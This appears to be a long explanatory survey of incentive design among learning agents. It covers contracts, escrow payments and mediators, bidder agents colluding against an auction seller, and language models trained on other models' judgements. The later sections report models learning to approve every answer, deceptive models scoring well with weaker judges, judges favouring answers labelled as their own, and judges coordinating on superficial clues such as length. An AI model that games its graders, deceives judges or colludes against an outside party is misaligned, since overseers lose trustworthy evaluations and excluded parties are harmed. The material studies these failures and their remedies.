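The proposer can reach this limit. It picks the behaviour with the highest total and writes a contract that fines any deviating agent as much as that agent could earn in the whole game. It then sets the signing payments so that every other agent gets exactly what it would have got by refusing. This leaves the other agents indifferent between accepting and refusing, but they accept in every equilibrium, because if they refused, the proposer could win them over with an arbitrarily small improvement. The proposer keeps the rest of the total, so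 it does best by making the total as large as possible.

The theorem requires every agent to see the full state of the environment. The agents must be able to write contracts with fines that large, for any combination of states and actions. They must also respond optimally at every point, including after a refusal, so that no agent can gain by making a threat it wouldn't carry out. Only one agent may propose contracts. Christoffersen and colleagues give an example with two proposers in which the total can fall short, because an agent may steer the game towards a situation where it could profitably refuse its partner's later offer.

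### Contracts between trained agents

The experiments used much simpler contracts, each with a single number for the agents to negotiate. In Cleanup, that number was a payment of up to 0.2 for each piece of waste an agent removed. The other agents funded the payment equally. In Harvest, the number was a fine of up to 10 for picking an apple with fewer than four other apples nearby.

In another game, Emergency Merge, an ambulance is behind a line of slower cars. The ambulance loses 100 for every step it spends on the road and each car loses 1, so the group gains if the cars make way. But each car would lose by waiting, so it has no reason to agree unless the ambulance offers it a subsidy for staying behind.

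Ordinary reinforcement learning worked well with contracts in the simple games. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with two, four or eight agents, groups with contracts reached the best total reward, while agents that could only give gifts did not. But in Cleanup with four or eight agents, ordinary reinforcement learning with contracts did poorly. Christoffersen and colleagues suspect that agents early in training hadn't yet learned how to behave under a contract, so the proposer misjudged what each contract was worth and stopped trying good ones.

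Their remedy, MOCA, separates the two problems. For most of the training, it imposes contracts at random, and the agents learn how to act under each one. It then freezes that behaviour, and the agents learn what to propose and accept. In Cleanup, Harvest and Emergency Merge, groups trained this way almost always did at least as well as a central program that controlled all the agents. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where the field was large enough for the agents to stay out of each other's way, and separate learners did best. MOCA also did worse than the central program in a public goods game.

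These figures are group totals averaged over five runs, so they don't show how the agents divided the gains. The agents' consent was also weaker than the theory assumes. To help the proposer explore, MOCA let only two randomly chosen agents accept or reject each proposal, so in a group of eight, five had no say in any given decision during this phase of training.

### What a contract fixes and what it doesn't

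Contracts work well against a giver that stops rewarding the recipient, because the giver can't stop during the episode and the recipient sees the terms before it acts. The agent that kept pulling the lever without reward had no way to tell, before acting, that the reward had stopped. An agent trained on random contracts has also learned what to do when the reward offered is too low, so it needn't carry a habit from a well-rewarded episode into an unrewarded one. Visible terms would also make a free-fall contract harder to hide, since the drop in reward would have to appear in them.

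If robots have to give up the reward they send, one that sent 50 for everything would lose 50 each time, which discourages false rewards. But in many systems a task's reward is only a score, which agents can't transfer. *History Matters* (Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) proposes virtual money for such cases. Agents would hold it separately from environment reward and use it, within transfer limits, to pay others for taking on tasks. An agent's balance would also summarise its past dealings. The money would still be worth only what other agents were willing to do for it later.

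Contracting does not correct badly written terms. If a contract rewards agents for firing the cleaning beam instead of removing waste, it will reward misses throughout the episode. The designers wrote the form of every contract in these experiments by hand, which Christoffersen and colleagues name as an obstacle to using contracts in more realistic settings.

Enforcement also depends on what the system can observe. A contract can fine the right agent if everybody's actions are observable. If only the resulting state is observable, each agent's departure from the plan must change that state in a different way for the contract to identify who departed. Suppose two agents should each remove one piece of waste and the system can observe only how much is left. If one piece remains, one of the agents shirked, but there is no way to tell which. Fining both would punish an innocent agent, and fining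 neither would leave the shirker unpunished.

Unequal bargaining power is the most serious problem, because it follows from the theorem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the proposer can demand a signing payment of 1. Both agents then cooperate, and the proposer ends with −1 + 1 = 0 and its partner with −1 − 1 = −2, which is what the partner would have got from mutual defection. In the Escape Room, the proposer can take all 9, whichever role it plays. The partner isn't exploited as defined here, but it gains nothing from cooperating. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that designers who care about fairness should limit the size of transfers and accept that this may reduce the total payoff.

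A patient giver could defeat a recipient's attempt to get more by hiding how little it would accept. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) study an outsider that can pay no-regret learners, send them signals and watch what they do. They prove that the outsider can learn every learner's rewards to any precision, in a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the size of the game. It can then use this knowledge to steer the learners to the equilibrium it wants.

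### Agreeing on a price in private

A contract needs somebody to propose the terms, but agents can also calculate a common price together. In *MEDIATE*, they do this for the tokens that MATE agents exchange as thanks.

The price has to be the same for every agent as well as the right size. In the two-player Coin Game, agents cooperated most when both used tokens worth 1 or both used tokens worth 2, and less when one used 1 and the other used 2. An agent with a larger token influences its partner more than its partner influences it.

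Each agent starts with a token of 0.1 and adjusts it at regular intervals by

0.1 × (relative change in its expected return) × (size of the lowest reward it has seen)

If an agent's expected return has risen by 20 per cent and its lowest reward so far is −2, it raises its token by 0.1 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.04. The agents then average their tokens without revealing them. An agent whose token is 0.6 might split it into 2.0, −3.1 and 1.7, keep one part and send the others to its two neighbours. Each agent adds up the parts it holds and announces only the sum. The three sums add up to the total of the three tokens, so every agent can calculate the average, but no single part or sum reveals any agent's token.

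In one version, each agent makes its next adjustment from the shared average, and in the other from its own previous value. These are averages over eight runs. The Coin Game columns show the share of coins that agents took in their own colour:

| | Coin Game, 2 agents, smaller rewards | Coin Game, 6 agents | Harvest, total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed token, adjusted from the average | 0.93 | 0.50 | 1,212 |
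| Agreed token, adjusted from own value | 0.97 | 0.41 | 1,232 |
| Each agent uses its own token | 0.86 | 0.18 | 1,204 |
| MATE with a fixed token of 1 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 1,177 |
| LIO | 0.69 | 0.17 | 1,192 |
| Plain learners | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1,220 |

Agents that ignored colour would score 0.5 with two players and about 0.17 with six. Agreement clearly mattered in the six-player game, where agents that set their own tokens barely beat plain learners. In Harvest, plain learners did about as well as all the other agents, so that result is not evidence that an agreed price helps.

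The averaging keeps each agent's report private but does not prevent false reports. If five of six agents report a token of 1 and the sixth reports 7, the average rises from 1 to 2, and nobody can tell who raised it. The method also assumes that agents expect roughly similar returns. Its designers did not test it against adversaries but say such tests would be useful.

### Payments in escrow and mediators

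Liu and colleagues ask what payments selfish players would agree to keep making if each payment were held in escrow and released only if the recipient did its part. In what they call a Self-Enforcing Transfer Equilibrium, each player receives at least as much as it could gain by departing from the plan, and pays no more than it would lose if the recipients departed from the plan in the way that hurt it most.

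In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation meets both conditions if each agent pays the other between 1 (the gain from defecting) and 2 (the loss to the partner). In the Escape Room, the lever agent must receive at least 1. If the lever agent left, the agent at the door would get −1 instead of 10, so by the second condition it would pay up to 11.

The two conditions ensure that an agent can't gain by changing only its action or only its payments, but it may still gain by changing both. At the upper end of that range, an agent at the door that pays 10.5 ends with −0.5. It would get −1 if it only stopped paying, so the second condition holds, but it would get 0 if it also stayed in the middle of the room. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and prove that in some two-player games, no set of such payments removes it and still gives the highest total.

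Within this limit, they show that players in games made up of separate two-player interactions can always support the behaviour with the highest total reward. A simple learning rule also leads players towards an equilibrium with payments, though not necessarily the one with the highest total. After each round, a player pays each neighbour the difference between what it got from their interaction and the least it could have got, given its own action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it pays 2 to a neighbour that cooperated and nothing to one that defected. A player needs to know only its own rewards to calculate the payment.

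Convergence may be slow. The bound on the remaining error shrinks with the sixth root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes 64 times as many rounds. The proof also assumes that every player pays the amount the rule sets. A player that underpaid would keep more in that round, and its neighbours couldn't easily tell because they don't know its rewards.

A mediator can close the gap in the Escape Room. In Liu and colleagues' version, the mediator announces a plan and a set of payments, one for each player, that can be positive or negative and sum to zero. Each player then joins or stays out. A player that joins must follow the plan as well as accept its payment, so it can't benefit from others' cooperation while departing from the plan itself. In any finite game, such a mediator can support any plan whose total payoff is at least that of the worst Nash equilibrium, including the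 plan with the highest total payoff.

A player can consent to a mediator's plan and still end up worse off than it would have been without a mediator. It joins if the plan gives it at least what it could secure if all the others acted against it. Liu and colleagues call such joint action a non-credible threat, since the others might not want to carry it out. In the game with two servers, an agent can secure 3.6 by itself, so it would consent to a plan that separates the agents and gives it 3.6 and the other 6.4. If they separated without a mediator, each would get at least 4.

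Kavner (2026), in *Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers*, considers groups that vote on a joint plan. Before the vote, members can sign contracts to pay one another if a particular option wins. A new plan needs everybody's vote, and otherwise the group gets a default. In his example, five agents have these rewards:

| Agent | Default | New plan | Payment under the new plan | New plan after payments |
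|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | +2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | +1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | +1 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 11 | −4 | 7 |

The new plan raises the total from 13 to 17, and after agent 5's payments nobody has a reason to vote against it. Kavner proves that when a plan needs unanimous support, there is always an arrangement with the highest total that no group of agents can profitably upset. For other voting rules, he shows only what a successful challenge would require.

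Every agent in this example had a veto, and agent 5 still kept the entire gain of 4. The veto guarantees the other agents what they had before, but whether they get any share of the gain depends on how they bargain.

### When the agreement harms somebody else

All these results count only the rewards of the participating agents. If those agents gain at the expense of someone outside the agreement, a more reliable way to reward one another also makes them more likely to harm that outsider.

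Kolumbus and colleagues show this for auctions. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth 10 to one bidder and 8 to another. If both bid those amounts, the first wins, pays 8 and gains 2.

Now suppose the first bidder's agent pays the second bidder's agent 0.01 whenever the second bids zero. The first also commits to bidding 10 by promising the second a very large payment if the first ever bids anything else. The second agent can then win only by paying at least 10 for something worth 8, so it learns to bid zero and take the 0.01, and the first wins the item for nothing. Once the agents have learned this, the seller's income falls from 8 to 0.

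The same arrangement works with any number of bidders as long as the two highest values differ, and with any no-regret learners. But it needs a limit on the size of payments. Otherwise bidders would compete to commit themselves, much like the agents fighting over the door, and there would be no equilibrium.

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. Without payments between bidders, mean-based learners in this example settle at a price of about 8, which leaves the first bidder with 2 and the second with nothing. If the first bidder pays the second 4 whenever the second bids zero, neither bids more than 4 in the long run. The first bidder's average payoff rises to 3.6 and the second's to 4, mostly at the expense of the seller, who gets less than half of what it got before. Kolumbus and colleagues confirmed the pattern of bids in simulations of 100,000 auctions. The bidder who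 values the item less now sometimes wins, but this wastes at most about 9 per cent of the item's value.

Even without a prior agreement, at least one bidder in both kinds of auction gains by letting its agent make such payments when nobody is paying yet. Kolumbus and colleagues extend this to many other games, including any in which learners could settle on an outcome with a lower total payoff than the best equilibrium in which nobody randomises. In some of these games, the payments benefit everybody. Auction bidders benefit because the seller isn't one of the learners.

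Human bidders who agreed that one would pay the other to stay out of an auction would have to trust each other, since the one who stayed out might not be paid, or might take the money and bid anyway. If the first agent pays automatically, and only when the second bids zero, neither risk remains. Automatic, conditional payment protects a recipient from a giver that stops paying, but it also keeps a cartel stable.

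Competition law limits payments between rival firms, but Kolumbus and colleagues argue that the rules for autonomous agents are much less clear. They note that trading bots in blockchain markets already pay to have particular transactions carried out first, and that some of the resulting strategies would be illegal in traditional markets. A seller who could veto the bidders' contract would do so, but the agents in these auctions pay one another outside the auction, where the seller can't block the payments.

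## Language models rewarded by other models' judgements

An agent in Cleanup or the Escape Room gets some reward from the game itself, in addition to any reward from other agents. A language model that explains a physics problem gets no reward unless a person or another model scores the explanation. Human scoring is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly leave it to other language models, known as judge models. In an early example, Constitutional AI (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model compare pairs of answers against written principles, then used its preferences instead of people's to train a model to avoid harmful answers.

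A judge model's assessment enters training in much the same way as an incentive. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token is an action drawn from its policy. The judge model reads the question and the finished answer and writes a score, which a program extracts. In a common method, the program then calculates

advantage = (score − average score in the batch) / standard deviation of the scores

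and makes every token in the answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A judge that gave 50 to everything would teach the model nothing, because every advantage would be zero. All that counts is which answers score above the others. Some methods use only this ranking and train the model to prefer the better-scored of two answers to the same question.

### Four models that mark one another's work

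*CoMAS* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained four copies of a small language model on one another's assessments. The models received 2,000 questions in mathematics, coding and science, without the correct answers, and discussed each one for eight rounds. In every round, one model proposed a solution, one listed every mistake it could find, and one scored the solution in light of that criticism. The system picked a model at random for each step, so a model could criticise or score its own solution.

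The score determines the rewards of both the solver and the critic:

| Score | Meaning | Solver's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The solution is correct and the criticism is unfounded | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | The solution has minor flaws | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | The critic found a fatal mistake | 0 | 1 |

The scorer gets 0 if the program can read its score and −1 if it can't. Its reward doesn't depend on whether the score was right.

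One of the published discussions shows how this can go wrong. The task was to find the length of a copper wire with a given mass, density and diameter, and the correct answer is about 5,000 cm. One solver made a mistake in converting units and answered 49.14 cm. The critic found the mistake but also reported several that didn't exist, and the solver got 0. The next solver answered 5,000 cm and got 0.5. The solver after that miscalculated the wire's cross-section and answered 4,840 cm. The critic gave the correct cross-section but then claimed that the wire was 2.38 cm long. The scorer dismissed the whole criticism and gave the solver 1, twice the score of the solver with the right answer.

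The rewards were often wrong, and not only in this discussion. Xue and colleagues compared them with the results of a program that had the correct answers. At the start of training, the model answered 38 per cent of validation questions correctly, and 40 per cent of the answers that the rewards marked as correct were correct. After 30 training steps, these figures had risen to 46 and 50 per cent, but the rewards marked only 29 per cent of the correct answers as correct. If the scored answers were correct as often as the validation answers, the rewards also marked 24 per cent of the wrong answers as correct.

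A model can learn from such a weak signal if it gets enough examples, and the four models produced 768,000. But a wrong answer in a style that passed 35 per cent of the time would earn more reward than a correct one. Xue and colleagues argue that their models didn't exploit the scorer, because the rewards became more accurate as the answers improved. The share of passed answers that were correct did rise, but the share of correct answers that passed peaked at 38 per cent after 10 steps and then mostly fell.

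### What the models gained

After training, a model answering alone averaged 56.2 per cent over seven benchmarks, up from 54.2 per cent. Xue and colleagues repeated this evaluation with five random seeds, but that doesn't show how much the result would vary if they trained the models again.

The largest gain for models trained in the group of four was 19.8 percentage points, on a test of school mathematics taken in AutoGen, a set-up in which several models work through a problem in conversation. Working alone, the untrained model scored 84 per cent on this test, but in AutoGen it scored only 52.6 per cent, so it had a lot of lost accuracy to recover. A single model that trained by criticising and scoring its own work gained even more, 20.8 points, which the judgement of other models can't explain.

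The average gains over the seven benchmarks, in percentage points, give a better idea of what the other models contributed:

| Models trained together | Answering alone | Majority of several answers | Debate | AutoGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 7.9 |
| Two identical | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 9.7 |
| Two different | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 6.6 |
| Four identical | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 9.8 |

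Outside AutoGen, a model that trained alone gained almost nothing, while groups of four did clearly better. However, larger groups also held longer discussions, and each of the four models trained on about 192,000 examples, compared with 48,000 for the single model. This could explain some of the difference.

### Rewards that rise while the work stays the same

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Xue and colleagues removed the scorer and had critics judge the solutions instead. The solver's reward was the share of critics that called its solution correct, and critics were rewarded for agreeing with one another. Average rewards rose from about 0.8 towards the maximum of 1, but benchmark results stayed roughly the same as before training or fell slightly.

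The models had learned to approve everything. In one example, a solver had to calculate the voltage that a magnetic field produces across a copper strip carrying a current. The correct answer is about 16 millionths of a volt, but the solver answered 0.95 volts, in effect copying the field strength from the question. Both critics called this correct, although one had first reported a calculation error. Similarly, in the Coin Game, agents that got a bonus for punishing in line with the group ended up punishing every action.

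Removing the critic made the scorers steadily stricter. Rewards fell, and the models again did worse than before training. With both in place, the critic gained whatever the solver lost, so they couldn't both earn the maximum by agreeing.

### A model that also writes the questions

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Evolve*, went a step further and had the model write questions too. One model plays all three roles. As Proposer it writes a question, as Solver it answers, and as Judge it scores both the question and the answer. The rewards are:

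- Proposer: one third each for the question's quality, its difficulty and correct formatting
- Solver: half for the answer's quality and half for formatting
- Judge: formatting only

A question counts as difficult if the Solver's answers to it score badly, so the Proposer could learn to ask questions that nobody can answer. Suppose an unanswerable question gets 0.2 for quality and the answers to it average 0.1. The Proposer earns (0.2 + 0.9 + 1)/3 = 0.70. For a clear but easy question with a quality of 1 and answers averaging 0.95, it earns slightly less, (1 + 0.05 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.68. A clear question whose answers average 0.5 earns more than either, at 0.83, but the Proposer has to find such questions.

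A filter keeps questions with a quality score below 0.7 out of the pool from which the Solver later draws. In the published procedure, the Proposer still gets its reward for these questions, so the filter protects the Solver's training but doesn't remove the Proposer's incentive to write them.

The system's average over 22 benchmarks rose from 55.3 to 59.9 per cent when the model could use some existing questions as examples, without their answers. Without the filter, the average reached only 56.2. Ordinary training on the same questions with their correct answers lowered the average to 53.9, but there were fewer than 1,000 questions, so this is a weak test of how much correct answers can help.

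The Solver and the Judge are the same network, so every update that raises the Judge's scores for the Solver's answers also changes the Judge. In LIO, each agent has separate parameters for choosing its actions and for rewarding other agents.

### What a judge has at stake

A model that learns from a judge's scores is in much the same position as any other recipient of incentives. It has no second measure for checking whether its score was deserved.

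A LIO giver rewards whatever raises its own return and gives less when it can. The scorer in CoMAS, by contrast, loses nothing by awarding a 3 and gains nothing if the solver improves, so it has no reason to give too little reward, to reward the wrong behaviour on purpose, or to stop giving rewards once the solver has formed a habit. The main dangers are therefore error and bias.

The end of rewards also matters less for a language model. An agent that keeps pulling a lever after its rewards stop loses something, but developers want a language model to keep answering well after training ends. If the judge's rewards trained it badly, the people who rely on its answers bear most of the loss. Without a reward from the environment, the model has no meaningful outside option against which to measure exploitation.

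Some judges, however, have an interest in the outcome. The critic in CoMAS receives more reward when the scorer accepts its complaints, so it gains from finding fault. A judge may also favour its own answers.

### Favouring one's own answers

A language model that judges its own answers may give them high marks because they are good, rather than because it is biased. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore uses three other language models as a reference for how good the answers are. It finds that the style of the answers and the data used in the judge's later training both affect how strongly the judge favours itself. The paper acknowledges that the reference models may also be biased.

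Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the influence of writing style. Ten models each chose a set of constraints for a story from a shared list, then judged these selections. The selections contain no prose, so a judge can't recognise its own way of writing, although the choices still differ between models.

When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, they no longer favoured their own. Once Chae and colleagues allowed for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the judges slightly favoured other models' selections. But they gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's, whether or not the labels were true. Hiding the source is therefore an easy precaution, though it may help less with ordinary prose, where a judge might recognise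 the style.

### Judges that believe wrong answers

A judge may also be unable to tell that a convincing answer is wrong. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) tested this by instructing some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to deceive. The copies had the same abilities, so a judge had to detect the deception itself. When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge's scores were a worse guide to honesty than random guessing.

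People and models can also deliberately mislead judges. In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025), judges facing manipulated text scored between 0.54 and 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A larger judge helps, but the strongest models have no larger judge to assess them. A second judge could assess the first, but then the second would need assessing too. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) makes this point about human raters and proposes comparing raters with one another instead.

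### Paying judges for what they reveal about other judges

Rewarding judges for agreeing with one another, the obvious way to compare them, can discourage honesty. In an example adapted from Miller and colleagues, with judges in place of people rating products, half of all answers are good. A judge gets a favourable impression of a good answer 85 per cent of the time and of a bad one 45 per cent of the time.

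If a judge has an unfavourable impression of an answer, the answer is probably bad, but there is still a 54 per cent chance that the next judge has a favourable impression. If the first judge were rewarded only for agreeing with the next, it would do best to report a favourable impression it didn't have.

Peer prediction pays for information instead. An operator uses each judge's report to calculate how likely another judge is to report a favourable impression. This probability is 71 per cent after a favourable report and 54 per cent after an unfavourable one. When the other judge reports, the first judge gets the natural logarithm of the probability that its own report had implied for that outcome. Its average payments are:

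| Judge's real impression | Reports favourable | Reports unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | −0.60 | −0.66 |
| Unfavourable | −0.75 | −0.69 |

Honesty earns a higher average payment in both rows. The operator can add 1 to every payment to make these averages positive without changing which is higher. The judge doesn't have to calculate anything if it trusts the operator to do so correctly.

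But honesty is best only if the other judge is honest too. Suppose all judges report a favourable impression of everything without reading it. Each then scores ln 0.71 = −0.34, while honest judges average about −0.63. No judge would gain by being the first to return to honesty, because an unfavourable report would score ln 0.54 = −0.62. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium, and *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) describes such equilibria as a weakness of the original method.

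A badly designed reward may not encourage honesty at all. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on language-model tools for economic theory, describes an attempt to use peer prediction to get honest grades. The proposed reward was based on comparing each grader's grade with a figure that was statistically independent of what the grader had observed, so a grader could do just as well by always giving the same grade. The tool's internal reviewer rejected the scheme.

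### Payments that make laziness worthless

Later methods use a judge's verdicts on many answers to detect whether it always reports the same thing. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) gives a payment rule under which judges earn strictly more in the honest equilibrium than with any strategy that skips looking at the answers.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, applied a related rule to language models. Several different models judge whether answers are correct. For each pair of judges, the system divides the answers into two batches and counts the combinations of verdicts in each. A batch of ten might look like this:

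| | Judge B: correct | Judge B: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A: correct | 5 | 1 |
| Judge A: incorrect | 1 | 3 |

The system calculates the determinant of each table, here 5 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 14, and multiplies the two determinants to get the reward. If the other batch gives the same counts, judge A's reward from this pair is 14 × 14 = 196. If judge A had called everything correct, the bottom row of each table would contain only zeros, so both determinants and the reward would be zero.

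Other strategies also earn payment, as the same formula shows:

| What the judges report | Determinant per batch | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Honest verdicts | 14 | 196 |
| A calls everything correct | 0 | 0 |
| A reverses all its verdicts | −14 | 196 |
| Both report whether the answer is long, and half are | 25 | 625 |

A judge that is consistently wrong receives the same reward as one that is consistently right, because its verdicts contain the same information. Chen, Zhu and colleagues restrict learning to policies close to a reference policy, such as honest reporting, which should prevent a judge from learning to reverse all its verdicts.

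Judging by length is harder to prevent. The proof that honesty earns the highest reward assumes that each judge has only one piece of private information about an answer. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, object that anybody marking an essay can also see its length, formatting and spelling at a glance. They prove that if judges can coordinate on such clues, no general method that relies only on judges' reports can guarantee that honest, careful assessment earns the highest reward. Such a method cannot distinguish agreement about the quality it is meant to measure from agreement about something else.

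Chen, Zhu and colleagues say that their system improved factual accuracy by over 10 per cent compared with existing methods and let models with 7 billion parameters match much larger ones. But the model that writes the answers gets its reward when its output matches the majority verdict, so it still learns any mistake that most judges share, even if they report honestly.

### Testing peer prediction on language models

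Qiu and colleagues used peer prediction to score the answers themselves. A small model, the predictor, estimates the probability that another model would give the answer it gave, both before and after reading the answer under assessment. The score is

ln(probability after reading / probability before reading)

If reading the answer raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the score is ln 2.5, or about 0.92. An honest, informative answer should make other answers easier to predict. If all models always gave the same empty answer, a well-informed predictor would already expect it and each model would score 0, so this version doesn't reward the low-effort answers that earned high rewards in the original example.

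To test the scores as a training reward, Qiu and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it on pairs of answers with high and low peer prediction scores. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy, although the predictor had only 135 million parameters. The same training with a judge model's scores worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

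They also measured how closely each kind of score matched the correctness of individual answers. A correlation of 0 means that the score reveals nothing:

| Parameters of the predictor or judge | Peer prediction | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction worked better with small models, while direct judging worked better with large ones. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak predictor can't work out the answer itself and relies heavily on what it reads, so an honest answer helps it much more than a deceptive one. A strong predictor needs less help, but that alone should reduce the correlation to zero, not make it negative. The best judge in the table still beat the best predictor, so peer prediction looks most useful where no judge of comparable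 strength exists.

The results also depended on the subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and close to zero in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, meaning that less accurate models tended to score higher.

In groups of four models with a 7-billion-parameter predictor, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least two of the models were deceptive. A 360-million-parameter predictor was more robust, giving mixed results only when three of the four were deceptive. The proof covers a model that deceives alone, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem.

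### Checkable answers, human audits and mixed panels

Some tasks need no judge, because a program can run code against tests or compare a final answer in mathematics with the correct one. A model can't persuade such a program to give it a higher score. But these verifiable rewards have no equivalent for essays or advice, and checking only the final answer also rewards a model that reached the correct answer through bad reasoning.

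Xue and colleagues compared their system with one that used a program to check answers. Models trained with the program gained an average of 1.3 points when answering alone, while those trained on one another's scores gained 2.0. The two systems also organised the models' discussions differently, so the result doesn't show that scores from other models are better than correct answers, but it suggests that inaccurate judges can sometimes be good enough for training.

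Human audits can cover tasks that a program can't check. Gao and colleagues suggest having trusted people assess a random sample, paying judges for agreeing with them on that sample and paying a fixed amount for everything else. Suppose that a careful assessment costs a judge 0.05 and matches the trusted assessment 80 per cent of the time, while judging by length costs nothing and matches it half the time. If a match pays 1 and the auditors check a share *p* of the verdicts, being careful is worthwhile when

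(0.8 − 0.5)*p* ≥ 0.05

so auditing one verdict in six is enough, whatever the other judges do.

It might seem that paying judges for agreeing with one another on the remaining verdicts would reduce the need for audits, but it increases it. If their errors are independent, two careful judges agree 68 per cent of the time, whereas two that go by length always agree. Being careful together then pays at least as well as going by length together only if

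0.8*p* + 0.68(1 − *p*) − 0.05 ≥ 0.5*p* + (1 − *p*)

which requires auditors to check about 60 per cent of verdicts. Gao and colleagues prove that the same holds for all the peer prediction methods they examined that could be combined with audits in this way. They had also used the simpler scheme for three years in a large class where students marked one another's work, and report that it worked well. A language model doesn't save effort as a student does, but training can still lead it to rely on length if that earns it as much reward.

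Mixed panels offer some protection against the errors of a particular model. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, groups of predictors tended to detect deception better than their best member. Xue and colleagues trained two models from different developers together, and conclude that such pairs consistently outperform identical ones. Their average gains support this for three of the four ways of using the models, but in the fourth, AutoGen, the mixed pair gained 6.6 points and the identical pair 9.7. A mixed panel can't correct an error that all its members share, such as relying on the same misleading clue.

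### Language models that sanction one another

Other researchers put language models into the kinds of games that economists use to study people. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), each model gets 20 tokens per round and decides how many to contribute to a common pool. It first chooses between a group whose members can't reward or punish anybody and one whose members get extra tokens, after the contributions are in, to spend on rewarding or punishing one another.

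A model that imposes sanctions is worse off for doing so, while everybody in the group benefits if the sanctions increase contributions. Each model therefore has an incentive to leave sanctioning to others, which creates a second dilemma on top of the first. In the paper, models trained to reason step by step became free-riders.

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) adds managers and elections to a similar game, so that models can compete for power over the group. The experimenters can also vary how much the players learn about who punished whom. The paper cites a 2006 experiment in which people voluntarily moved to groups that allowed sanctions.

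Unlike the incentives in LIO, these sanctions do not change a model's parameters. The model reads about a fine of 3 tokens, so the fine is closer to a message than to a training reward. The model may contribute more in the next round, treat the fine as unfair or ignore it.
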